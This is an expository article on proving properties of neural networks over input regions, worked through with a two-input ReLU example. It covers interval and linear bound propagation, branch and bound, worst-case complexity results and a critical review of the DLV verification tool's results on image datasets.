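# Verifying neural networks over large input regions

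## What it means to verify a network over a region of inputs

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with reasoning about programs instead of running them on samples. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs, and tries to return either a proof that the requirement holds on every input in the set or an input on which it fails.

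*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a 2001 method by Zakrzewski for simple networks with one hidden layer. Verifying non-trivial networks became feasible only around 2017, when researchers began to exploit the structure of the ReLU, a very common kind of neuron. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that early work targeted controllers for autonomous systems. Work on image classifiers followed.

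A network computes a function f that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. Let X be the input region, meaning the set of inputs that the proof has to cover, and let Y be the set of acceptable outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the verification problem as the question whether

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. Verifiers generally work by searching for one, but verifying the network requires proving that none exists, not just failing to find one.

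The easiest region to write down is a box, or hyper-rectangle, which has a lower and an upper limit for each input. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an approaching aircraft whose speed may be anything from 0 to 500 mph. Adding limits on its distance and angle of approach gives a three-dimensional box. A box whose sides all have the same length is a hypercube.

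An ε-ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of a chosen input x₀. Distance usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, which makes the ball a hypercube of side 2ε centred at x₀. Researchers use these balls to define local robustness, the property they have studied most. If a network labels the picture x₀ a cat, local robustness requires it to label every other input in the ball a cat too.

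A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the cat score has to be higher than every other score throughout the ball. To check this, verifiers add a layer that subtracts each other score from the cat score and outputs the smallest difference. The property holds if this difference stays above zero throughout the ball. Bunel and colleagues show that the same method works for any combination of "and" and "or" over linear conditions on the outputs.

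A network with two inputs is enough to see how all this works in practice. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use one whose inputs x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 1. It has two hidden neurons and computes

output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 1. Let the property be that the output never exceeds 2.5 anywhere on the unit square. It is true, and one can check it by hand: where x₁ is at least x₂ the output equals 2x₁, elsewhere it equals x₁ + x₂, and neither of these can exceed 2. With thousands of neurons there are far too many cases to go through in this way.

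### Testing, soundness and completeness

A tester would run the network on some inputs and check the outputs. The four corners of the square give 0, 1, 2 and 2, and a million random points would also stay at or below 2. These results would be evidence for the property but not proof, because they would be the same if the network violated the property only in a small part of the square that the points missed.

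In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot describe the difference between testing and verification in terms of the number of failures. A test that finds n bad inputs shows that there are at least n, but a security guarantee requires an upper limit on the number, preferably zero. Edsger Dijkstra made the same complaint about ordinary software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The difference matters most when an attacker chooses the inputs. A model that withstands one quick method of generating adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer) may still fail against a slower, more thorough method.

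A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Definitions of completeness vary. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as complete if it always returns a proof or a counterexample in finite time, while Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that it confirm every true property. They point out that, under this weaker definition, a search for counterexamples is complete if it reports "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search is also unsound, so testing cannot replace a proof.

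Even a sound verifier's proof may not hold for the deployed network. The proof is about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds after every step. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of the steps. In double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

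Rounding also affects the verifier's own arithmetic. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) state that their tool's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to rounding error. This error probably matters little when nobody has tampered with the network and the property holds by a wide margin, but nearly every proof in the field assumes that it does not change the result.

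### Three meanings of "large"

Someone who claims to have verified a network over a large region could mean that each input's range is wide, covering much or all of the values it can take, as with the speeds from 0 to 500 mph or the unit square in the example.

Calling a region large can also mean that many inputs vary at once. The region's effective input dimension is the number of inputs that are free to vary. An ε-ball around a photograph lets every pixel change, so it has thousands of dimensions, though it is very thin along each. If all but two of the same network's inputs stay fixed, the region has an effective input dimension of two.

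An engineer would most like the region to contain a large share of the inputs the network will receive in use. An aircraft controller has only a few inputs, with known physical limits, so a box that gives each input a wide range can cover every situation the designers allow for. Such a region is much harder to define for photographs. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases the set of inputs a network will receive has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers usually approximate it with small regions around each training example.

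These regions are a tiny fraction of the input space. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs. If each value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, all possible images of this size form a cube with 3,072 axes. A common choice of ε is 8/255, which lets each value move up or down by 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ball then has sides of 16/255, so it fills (16/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴, of the cube. Balls of this size around all 50,000 training images would together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of it.

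A tiny share of the cube's volume may not be a tiny share of the photographs people take, because almost every point in the cube is coloured static that no camera will ever record. But these figures do rule out covering the whole cube with small pieces. Cutting each axis into ten gives 10⁵ boxes for a network with five inputs, which a computer can work through, and 10³⁰⁷² boxes for a CIFAR-10 image.

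### Bounding the output over a whole region

Even the unit square has infinitely many points, so a verifier has to pass whole sets through the network instead of single inputs. Bound propagation does this by computing, layer by layer, limits on the network's values that hold across the region.

The simplest version uses intervals. On the unit square, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and raises the lower end of the second to 0. Adding the two intervals gives an output between 0 and 3. The true maximum is 2, so the bound of 3 is correct but too loose to prove that the output is at most 2.5.

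The upper bound of 3 is 1 too high because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as though they had separate inputs. To reach 3, the first neuron would have to output 2, which requires x₂ = 1, but the second would have to output 1, which requires x₂ = 0. Wang and colleagues call this the dependency problem and give a shorter example. For x between 0 and 1, the expression 2x − x also lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2.

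Interval bounds take very little compute, and how loose they are depends partly on the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) made the interval bound part of the training objective. The resulting networks had tight interval bounds, unlike networks in general.

For a network trained in the ordinary way, the standard method is linear bound propagation. The verifier bounds each neuron's value above and below with linear formulas in the inputs, instead of with two numbers. Weighted sums of linear formulas are also linear, so the parts of the network that compute them introduce no error. The ReLU is harder to handle because it has a kink at zero.

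Suppose the verifier has already shown that the value z going into a ReLU lies between l and u for every input in the region. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and outputs z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and outputs 0. In either case the neuron is stable, and a linear formula describes it exactly. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is unstable, meaning the bounds allow it to be on for some inputs in the region and off for others.

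For an unstable neuron, the verifier encloses the kinked graph between two straight lines. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The widely used CROWN method picks α by a rule of thumb. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts α by gradient descent to get the tightest final bound. LeCates and Wu report that the top two tools in the two most recent verification competitions both build on α-CROWN.

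In the example, the first neuron is stable on the unit square and contributes exactly x₁ + x₂. The second is unstable with l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding the two gives

output ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5.

A linear formula reaches its largest value on a box when each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. Here that is the corner (1, 1), where the formula gives 2.5, exactly the limit the property allows. Linear bounds therefore prove the property in a single pass, but they would not prove the stronger property "at most 2.2", which is also true.

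Now shrink the region to a box of half-width 0.1 around the point (0.8, 0.2). It covers 4% of the square. On this box x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Both neurons are stable. The linear formulas add up to exactly 2x₁, so the output lies between 1.4 and 1.8, and these limits are the true ones. (Intervals still give 1.2 to 2.0, because they miss the fact that x₂ cancels out.)

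Small balls are much easier to verify, in large part because the linear bounds on a ReLU are tighter when its input range is narrow. If the input ranges from −r to r, the upper bound passes r/2 above the kink, so doubling the range doubles the possible error. Widening the region also makes more neurons unstable, meaning that their input ranges include both negative and positive values. In a deep network the errors accumulate, because loose bounds in one layer become the starting ranges for the next.

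### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to settle whether the property holds, the verifier can split the problem into smaller ones. This method is called branch and bound, and Bunel and colleagues adapted it from optimisation as a common framework for verifiers. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled subproblems. It picks one, splits it and computes bounds for each part. It drops any part on which the bounds prove the property, and puts the others back on the list. It also tests concrete inputs along the way, and if one violates the property, the search ends with a counterexample. If the list becomes empty, the property is proved.

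One way to split is to cut the input region. In the example, plain intervals prove "at most 2.5" after two cuts. Cutting at x₁ = 0.5 is enough to prove the bound on the lower half, but the upper half needs a second cut at x₂ = 0.5.

| Box | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Interval bound on the output | At most 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 3 | not proved |
| x₁ up to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | −1 to 0.5 | 2 | proved |
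| x₁ from 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | −0.5 to 1 | 3 | not proved |
| x₁ from 0.5, x₂ up to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | 2.5 | proved |
| x₁ from 0.5, x₂ from 0.5 | 1 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.5 | proved |

The three proved boxes together make up the whole square, so the property holds everywhere on it.

Wang and colleagues proved that repeated halving brings interval bounds within any chosen distance of the true values in a finite number of steps, but the bounds may never become exact. In the example, the property "at most 2" is true, but no finite number of cuts is enough to prove it with intervals. Any box that touches the edge x₁ = 1 and has height h in the x₂ direction gets a bound of 2 + h, and h is always greater than zero.

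The other way to split is to treat the inputs that turn an unstable neuron on separately from those that turn it off. In the example, only the second neuron is unstable. The output is 2x₁ when it is on and x₁ + x₂ when it is off. Neither formula exceeds 2 on the square, so a single split proves that the output is at most 2. Interval bounds could not prove this by splitting the inputs, however finely they were divided.

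Larger networks also become linear functions once every unstable neuron is fixed, and the remaining problem is then easy to solve. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, but U unstable neurons can produce up to 2^U cases (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*). The limit is already about 10¹⁵ with 50 unstable neurons.

In practice, a verifier is designed to check only a small fraction of the possible activation patterns. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as a tree in which each branch fixes one more neuron. When the bounds rule out a counterexample at a node, the verifier skips everything below it. How much of the tree it can skip depends on how tight the bounds are. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

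Fixing a neuron does not always improve the bounds right away. The split imposes a condition on the inputs (in the example, that x₁ is at least x₂). *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that ordinary linear bound propagation handles each neuron separately and cannot pass this condition on. The β-CROWN method solves this by adding the condition to the bounds with an adjustable weight. It can process many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors.

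Whether it is better to split the input region or the neurons depends largely on the number of inputs. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the input region was highly effective on small problems with few inputs but often inadequate for large networks. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that halving input ranges becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. One cut through an ε-ball around a CIFAR-10 image narrows the range of one input and leaves the other 3,071 unchanged, while cutting every axis once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, or about 10⁹²⁵. For inputs with many dimensions, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes splitting on neurons as far more efficient.

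Verifiers tend to split on inputs for controllers and on neurons for image classifiers. Splitting on neurons avoids the difficulty of splitting across many pixels, but a larger ball is still harder to verify because it makes more neurons unstable.

### Which region to verify

So far we have taken the input region X as given. That was harmless for the two-input network, where the region was the whole square. For an image classifier, someone has to choose X, and Goodfellow and Papernot saw two limitations in how people were choosing it.

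Verifiers showed that a network's predicted class stayed constant in a neighbourhood of a specific point x. But nobody can list all the points around which the class should stay constant, because that would require anticipating every natural input. For example, a proof for every image in a test set doesn't cover photographs taken later.

The other limitation concerns the neighbourhoods, which Goodfellow and Papernot called "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". Researchers choose small balls because people agree that everything inside a small enough ball belongs to the same class. The true region of constant class is presumably larger, less regular in shape and harder to specify. For example, moving the cat in a photograph slightly to the left doesn't change the class, but it can change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

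Making the balls bigger does not fix this. A ball big enough to contain the shifted cat image will also contain images that are not cats, and the label should change for those. The property would then be false even for a perfect classifier, and a verifier would correctly return a counterexample.

Goodfellow and Papernot wanted a proof that covers all "legal inputs", meaning those the model should classify correctly. They were not sure that one was possible. They wrote that perhaps no model will ever classify all of its legal inputs correctly, in which case even an ideal verifier could not produce such a proof.

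## How the worst-case cost depends on the number of inputs

The largest possible region is the whole input space, where every input may take any value. Complexity theorists have worked out how the computation needed for a proof over that region can grow with the size of the network and the number of inputs. Their theorems concern the worst case, which is the hardest network of a given size to verify.

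### NP-completeness

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem could be used to solve all of them quickly, but nobody has found one.

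In neural network verification, the proposed solution is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the result but found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof.

To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input, running the network on it and checking the output. But the guessed number might have so many digits that just writing it down would take too long. Sälzer and Lange guess which ReLUs are on instead, which takes one bit per neuron. With that pattern fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program finds a suitable input or shows that there is none. (A linear program maximises a linear formula under linear constraints, and computers can solve one in polynomial time.)

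The other half translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions, each on three variables. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so the translation has to rule out inputs like 0.3. Katz and colleagues designed a component to do this, but it failed to exclude such values. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

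Verification stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard when the weights and biases are restricted to three values (zero, one positive and one negative). But these proofs all translate a logical formula into a network whose number of inputs grows with the number of variables in the formula, so they don't establish how hard it is to verify a network with five inputs.

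### Counting linear regions

A ReLU network's input space divides into a finite number of pieces, called linear regions, and the network is linear on each. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. With two inputs, 50 neurons give 50 lines, which cut the plane into at most 1,276 pieces. Nearly all of the roughly 10¹⁵ conceivable on/off patterns therefore never occur. In general, n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most about n^d pieces.

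In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry turned this into a verification algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm solves a linear program on each piece for every condition on the output. Its running time is polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed, but grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give a version for any fixed depth. Inside one piece, the neurons of the second hidden layer also depend linearly on the inputs, so they cut it along further hyperplanes into at most about n^d smaller pieces. Each hidden layer can multiply the count by n^d again. A network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, therefore has at most about

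n^((ℓ−1)d)

linear regions, where n is the number of neurons in its widest hidden layer.

This bound already covers the whole input space, so widening the range of an input doesn't raise it. Letting one more input vary multiplies the bound by n^(ℓ−1).

Take five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which is the size of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers often use as a test. The formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, regions. The 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on/off patterns, so counting regions improves the limit by a factor of about 10³⁹. It is still far too many to go through one by one. (A more careful count of the pieces that 50 hyperplanes can make in five dimensions lowers the limit to about 10³⁸, which doesn't help much.)

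The advantage disappears quickly as inputs are added. With nine inputs, 50⁵⁴ is already larger than 2³⁰⁰, the total number of patterns (about 10⁹⁰). With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives about 10³¹³¹⁵, which is too large to be a useful limit. For images, the number of neurons that can switch limits the worst-case computation.

### Looking for a better algorithm

Enumeration is slow because d is in the exponent of n. An algorithm that took 2^d × n steps would be far faster. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, it would need about a million steps, compared with 10³⁰ for n^d. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a polynomial whose exponent doesn't depend on d, though f may grow very fast.

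Some questions about networks are tractable in this sense, such as whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. Froese and colleagues studied a more basic question called positivity, which is whether the output is above zero for at least one input. Answering "no" amounts to verifying that the output never exceeds zero over the whole input space.

Positivity is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d, even for networks with one hidden layer. W[1] is a class of problems that researchers believe are not all fixed-parameter tractable, and a W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. A typical example is finding a clique of size k in a graph with n nodes, meaning k nodes all linked to each other. The obvious method tries about n^k groups of nodes.

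The proof translates multicoloured clique, a variant of the clique problem in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the input's value selects a node. Each node has a whole number as its code, chosen so that no two pairs of codes have the same sum.

Suppose there are three colours, and the codes are 1 and 2 for the red nodes, 4 and 8 for the blue ones and 13 for the only green one. The network adds up two kinds of spikes, each built from three ReLUs:

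- For each colour, a spike reaches 1 when the input equals the code of a node of that colour, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8.
- For each pair of colours, a spike reaches 1 when the two inputs add up to the sum for a linked pair of nodes, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4.

If nodes 1, 4 and 13 are all linked to each other, the input (1, 4, 13) sets off three node spikes and three link spikes, so the output is 6. If the graph has no three-node clique, at least one spike is missing at every input, so the output never exceeds 5. Subtracting 5 gives a network whose output is positive for some input exactly when the graph has a three-node clique.

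The network has k inputs however large the graph is, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for positivity would also give one for finding cliques. Extra layers make positivity harder to decide. Froese and colleagues showed that it is W[ℓ−1]-hard for ℓ layers, where W[2], W[3] and so on are classes of presumably harder problems. The hardness increases with depth because the layers can simulate a logical formula that alternates between "and" and "or".

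Limiting the region to a box doesn't avoid the problem, because the codes all lie in a bounded range. Shrinking the box doesn't help in the worst case either, because a network with correspondingly larger first-layer weights is just as hard to verify on the smaller box.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also concluded that enumeration is essentially optimal, meaning that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. This conclusion relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is a quantity that becomes negligible next to n as n grows.

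ETH is false. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted refutations in October 2026 and that a simpler one followed within a month. The proof that enumeration is optimal relied on ETH, so it no longer holds. The NP-hardness and W-hardness results still stand, because the translations behind them don't use ETH. But ETH would also have implied that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, so there is now one less reason to believe that.

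None of this makes verifiers faster today. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

### Approximate answers and deep networks

Froese and colleagues showed that estimating the largest output within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer. In the clique example, the largest output is 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 if it doesn't, so an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of a thousand would be enough to tell whether the clique exists.

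The same difficulty affects the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. A small constant would be useful for verification because, if the cat score leads by a margin m and the constant for that margin is L, the label cannot change within a distance of m/L. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d with one hidden layer. Approximating it within any factor is also NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d with two hidden layers. Adding a final ReLU to the clique network shows why approximation is hard. If there is no clique, the output is zero everywhere, so the Lipschitz constant is also zero.

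Some special designs are exceptions. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. For these networks, Froese and colleagues compute the Lipschitz constant in 2^d times polynomial time when distance is measured as the largest change to any one input.

If the network can be arbitrarily deep, positivity is NP-hard even with a single input. The proof packs many choices into one number, much as 472 contains the digits 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer computes a step function that rises by one at each multiple of 100, which gives the 4. The next layer subtracts 400 and finds the 7 in the same way. Once the network has extracted all the digits, the remaining layers treat them as separate inputs.

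### Limits of interval analysis and other relaxations

These theorems also imply that any sound method that runs in polynomial time must fail to prove some true properties, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. This applies to a single pass of linear bounds and to any tighter convex relaxation (a method that encloses the possible values of one or several neurons in a convex shape) that runs in polynomial time.

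Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a stronger result for interval bounds that doesn't depend on any conjecture. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* considers three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where the output should be negative, positive and negative. A network with one hidden layer can get the sign right at every distance below 1 from each point, but no ReLU network of any size or shape lets interval analysis prove this for all those distances.

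The output of such a network must change sign at −1 and at 1, so it is zero at both. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, the range that interval analysis computes for some smaller interval strictly between them contains that output. There is therefore an interval inside (−1, 1) on which the true output is always positive but the computed range contains zero.

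The theorem applies only to regions that extend up to each other. If there are gaps between them, deeper networks may not be subject to it, and earlier work showed that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function. Networks with one hidden layer are limited even when there are gaps. Mirman and colleagues placed points two units apart with alternating signs and asked for proofs of the correct sign within a distance α of each point. No network with one hidden layer allows this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is 9 or more when α is 0.5.

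Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the low accuracy of provably robust image classifiers. The three-point theorem seems a weak explanation on its own, because the small balls in image benchmarks usually leave wide gaps between classes. The theorem also applies only to a single pass. Cutting the troublesome interval into enough pieces would complete the proof, because the true output there stays above some positive number.

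### What the worst case implies for trained networks

The clique network is designed to encode graphs, and training on photographs or flight data would not produce it. Hardness theorems show that no fast method works for every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify.

It is hard to say what would make trained networks easier to verify, though. Froese and colleagues point out that small, sparse weights are not enough, since the one-hidden-layer networks they construct already have them. One would need to know that a network has few linear regions and that they are easy to list, and it is unclear whether trained networks meet this condition. Sälzer and Lange doubt that anyone will find a practically useful class of networks for which the problem is always easy.

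Verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Stable neurons don't count towards this number, so verifying a network over a tiny ball around a photograph can be manageable despite the ball's thousands of dimensions, as long as few neurons are unstable. With 20 unstable neurons there are at most about a million cases, whether the network has five inputs or 3,072. Some researchers train networks to have few unstable neurons.

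## Deep Learning Verification (DLV): searching boxes in selected feature dimensions

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) presented a tool called Deep Learning Verification (DLV) and tried to verify an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Other verifiers at the time could handle a few hundred neurons. DLV runs the network on a finite grid of points in a region and relies on assumptions about the points in between, instead of computing bounds on the output over the region. To keep the grid small, it varies only selected values in the network.

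### Steps and ladders

DLV can search a box around the pixels of a picture x, or around the activations (the values that neurons take) that x produces in some hidden layer. DLV uses ranges of activation values, whereas later methods describe regions by which neurons are on or off. The user has to choose a box small enough that a person would give everything in it the same label.

DLV moves through the box by manipulations, each of which raises or lowers one or more of the selected values by a fixed amount, called the span. If two values are selected, each can go down, stay the same or go up, so there are eight possible manipulations, excluding the case where neither changes. Huang and colleagues wanted manipulations to represent scratches, bad weather or a different camera angle, but the tool implements only these fixed steps. Later researchers modelled such changes with a few meaningful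 inputs.

A ladder is a sequence of manipulations that starts at x and continues until the next one would leave the box. Each step defines a smaller box, with the old point and the new point at opposite corners. The set of ladders must be complete, meaning it includes every allowed step from every point it reaches, and the small boxes together must cover the whole region. DLV then checks the network's label at every point on the ladders. If the label never changes, the network is "safe with respect to the manipulations".

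Having a constant label on the ladders is a weaker property than being safe on the whole region. Theorem 1 shows that if the label is constant on the whole region, it is also constant on the ladders. Theorem 2 shows the converse, but only if every manipulation is minimal.

A step is minimal if every point that a finer step could reach along the way has the same label as at least one end of the step. Suppose a step goes from 0 to 1, and the network's label is "cat" up to 0.4, "dog" from 0.4 to 0.6, and "cat" after that. The step is not minimal, because both ends are labelled "cat" and checking only them misses the "dog" region. If the label were "dog" all the way from 0.4 to 1, the step would be minimal, because checking the far end would reveal the change.

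Huang and colleagues call their analysis sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal. Under the definitions used here, soundness also requires minimal manipulations, because without them DLV can miss a counterexample and report "safe".

### Refining the steps from layer to layer

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a set of steps is minimal is intractable for a large network. They partly address this by repeating the search in deeper layers with finer steps. They search deeper layers because researchers think that networks gradually transform images until a linear classifier can separate the classes.

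The box in each layer, mapped backwards, has to cover the box in the layer before it. For each step in the earlier layer, some sequence of steps in the deeper layer also has to reproduce it. Under these conditions, safety with respect to the deeper steps implies safety with respect to the earlier ones (Theorem 3). DLV continues until it finds a counterexample or reaches the output layer.

DLV uses Z3, an SMT solver, to find boxes and spans that meet these conditions. An SMT solver looks for values that make a logical formula true, and the formula can include arithmetic. Here the formula requires, roughly, that for every point and step in one layer there is a matching sequence of steps in the next. Exact solutions led to spans so small that the search took too long, so Huang and colleagues required the sequence to match only to within a chosen precision.

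DLV also uses Z3 to help convert changed activations back into an image. When no image produces those activations, DLV discards the point.

A network with two inputs shows why refinement matters. Huang and colleagues trained it to classify points as above or below a curve, then searched a box of half-width 1 around (3.59, 1.11) with a span of 1. All nine grid points had the same label, although the curve ran through the box and both labels occurred in it. The network was therefore safe with respect to these manipulations even though it was unsafe on the region. DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, selected two of its 20 neurons and found a point with the other label.

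### Selecting dimensions and grouping them into features

Huang and colleagues tested DLV on a handwritten-digit classifier whose first hidden layer has 21,632 neurons, far too many to vary together. DLV selects the neurons whose activations are furthest from the layer's average, up to a number the user sets. They reason that extreme activations represent more explicit knowledge, so changing them is more likely to change the label. They also tried selecting neurons by derivatives, which worked less well.

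Each selected neuron p gets a span s and a number of spans m. Its activation may range from s × m below its original value to s × m above it. The other neurons in the layer keep their original activations.

Even a few dozen dimensions are too many to search jointly, so DLV divides them into groups, which Huang and colleagues call features. They assume that features are independent and can therefore be changed one at a time, in any order. If the features have d₁, …, d_m dimensions, searching them separately replaces one search of 2^(d₁+…+d_m) cases with m searches of 2^d₁, …, 2^d_m cases. For 40 dimensions, a joint search has 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², cases, while separate searches of four groups of ten have 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 in total.

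In the image experiments, each feature had five dimensions, and each activation could go down by one span, stay the same or go up by one span. A full grid over 40 dimensions would have 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, points. Dividing those dimensions into eight separate features gives eight smaller grids with a total of 8 × 3⁵ = 1,944 points.

DLV can visit the features in a fixed order, which Huang and colleagues call single-path search, or try many orders. Multi-path search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that samples sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones.

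### Results on four image datasets

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop. They set the span to 1 in every image experiment and allowed one span in each direction.

| Dataset | Layer searched | Dimensions selected, at most | Time to find a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | first hidden | 150 | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | first hidden | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
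| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | first hidden | 1,000 | seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet (photographs) | second hidden | 20,000 | not given |

For most MNIST images, DLV changed the label by altering at most 100 activations, and for some it needed fewer than 30. When the limit was 40 activations, about 0.2% of the layer, it completed its search through the whole network on some images and reported them safe.

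On one CIFAR-10 picture, Huang and colleagues raised the number of dimensions searched in steps of 20. The picture was safe up to 125 dimensions, but at 145 DLV found a change that made the network label it a truck. On traffic signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to find a change that made the network classify a stop sign as a 30 speed limit. It took seconds to find one that made the network classify an 80 speed limit as a 30, with 99% confidence.

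The ImageNet classifier was VGG16, a 16-layer network. DLV made it label one street sign a bird house by changing 6,346 activations. For another street sign, DLV searched 20,000 dimensions, found no counterexample and reported the picture safe. DLV kept more than 99% of the 3,211,264 neurons in the searched layer fixed, although *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits it with scaling to VGG16.

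Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two standard attacks on 500 MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) changes the pixels that most influence the output, a few at a time. At the most aggressive settings, FGSM changed the label of 97.2% of the images, DLV 98% and JSMA 99%. JSMA's counterexamples were the closest to the original images, at an average distance of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for DLV's and 0.32 for FGSM's.

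DLV's success rate depended heavily on how many dimensions the user chose to include, rising from 52.3% with 75 dimensions to 79% with 150 and 98% with 450. The search with 75 dimensions found no counterexample for 47.7% of the images, but the search with 450 found one for at least 95% of those. These were single-path searches, so failing to find a counterexample did not prove that none existed.

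### What a "safe" result guarantees

Goodfellow and Papernot praised DLV for scaling to ImageNet classifiers but said it could not give an absolute guarantee. They pointed out that DLV assumes only some of the hidden units matter for a given input, so it could miss a counterexample that changes one of the others.

Huang and colleagues say that DLV finds any counterexample that exists "for the given region and family of manipulations". This answers the objection in a sense, because a region in which the other units stay fixed contains no counterexample that changes them. But that region is much smaller than readers might expect from a claim that a picture is safe.

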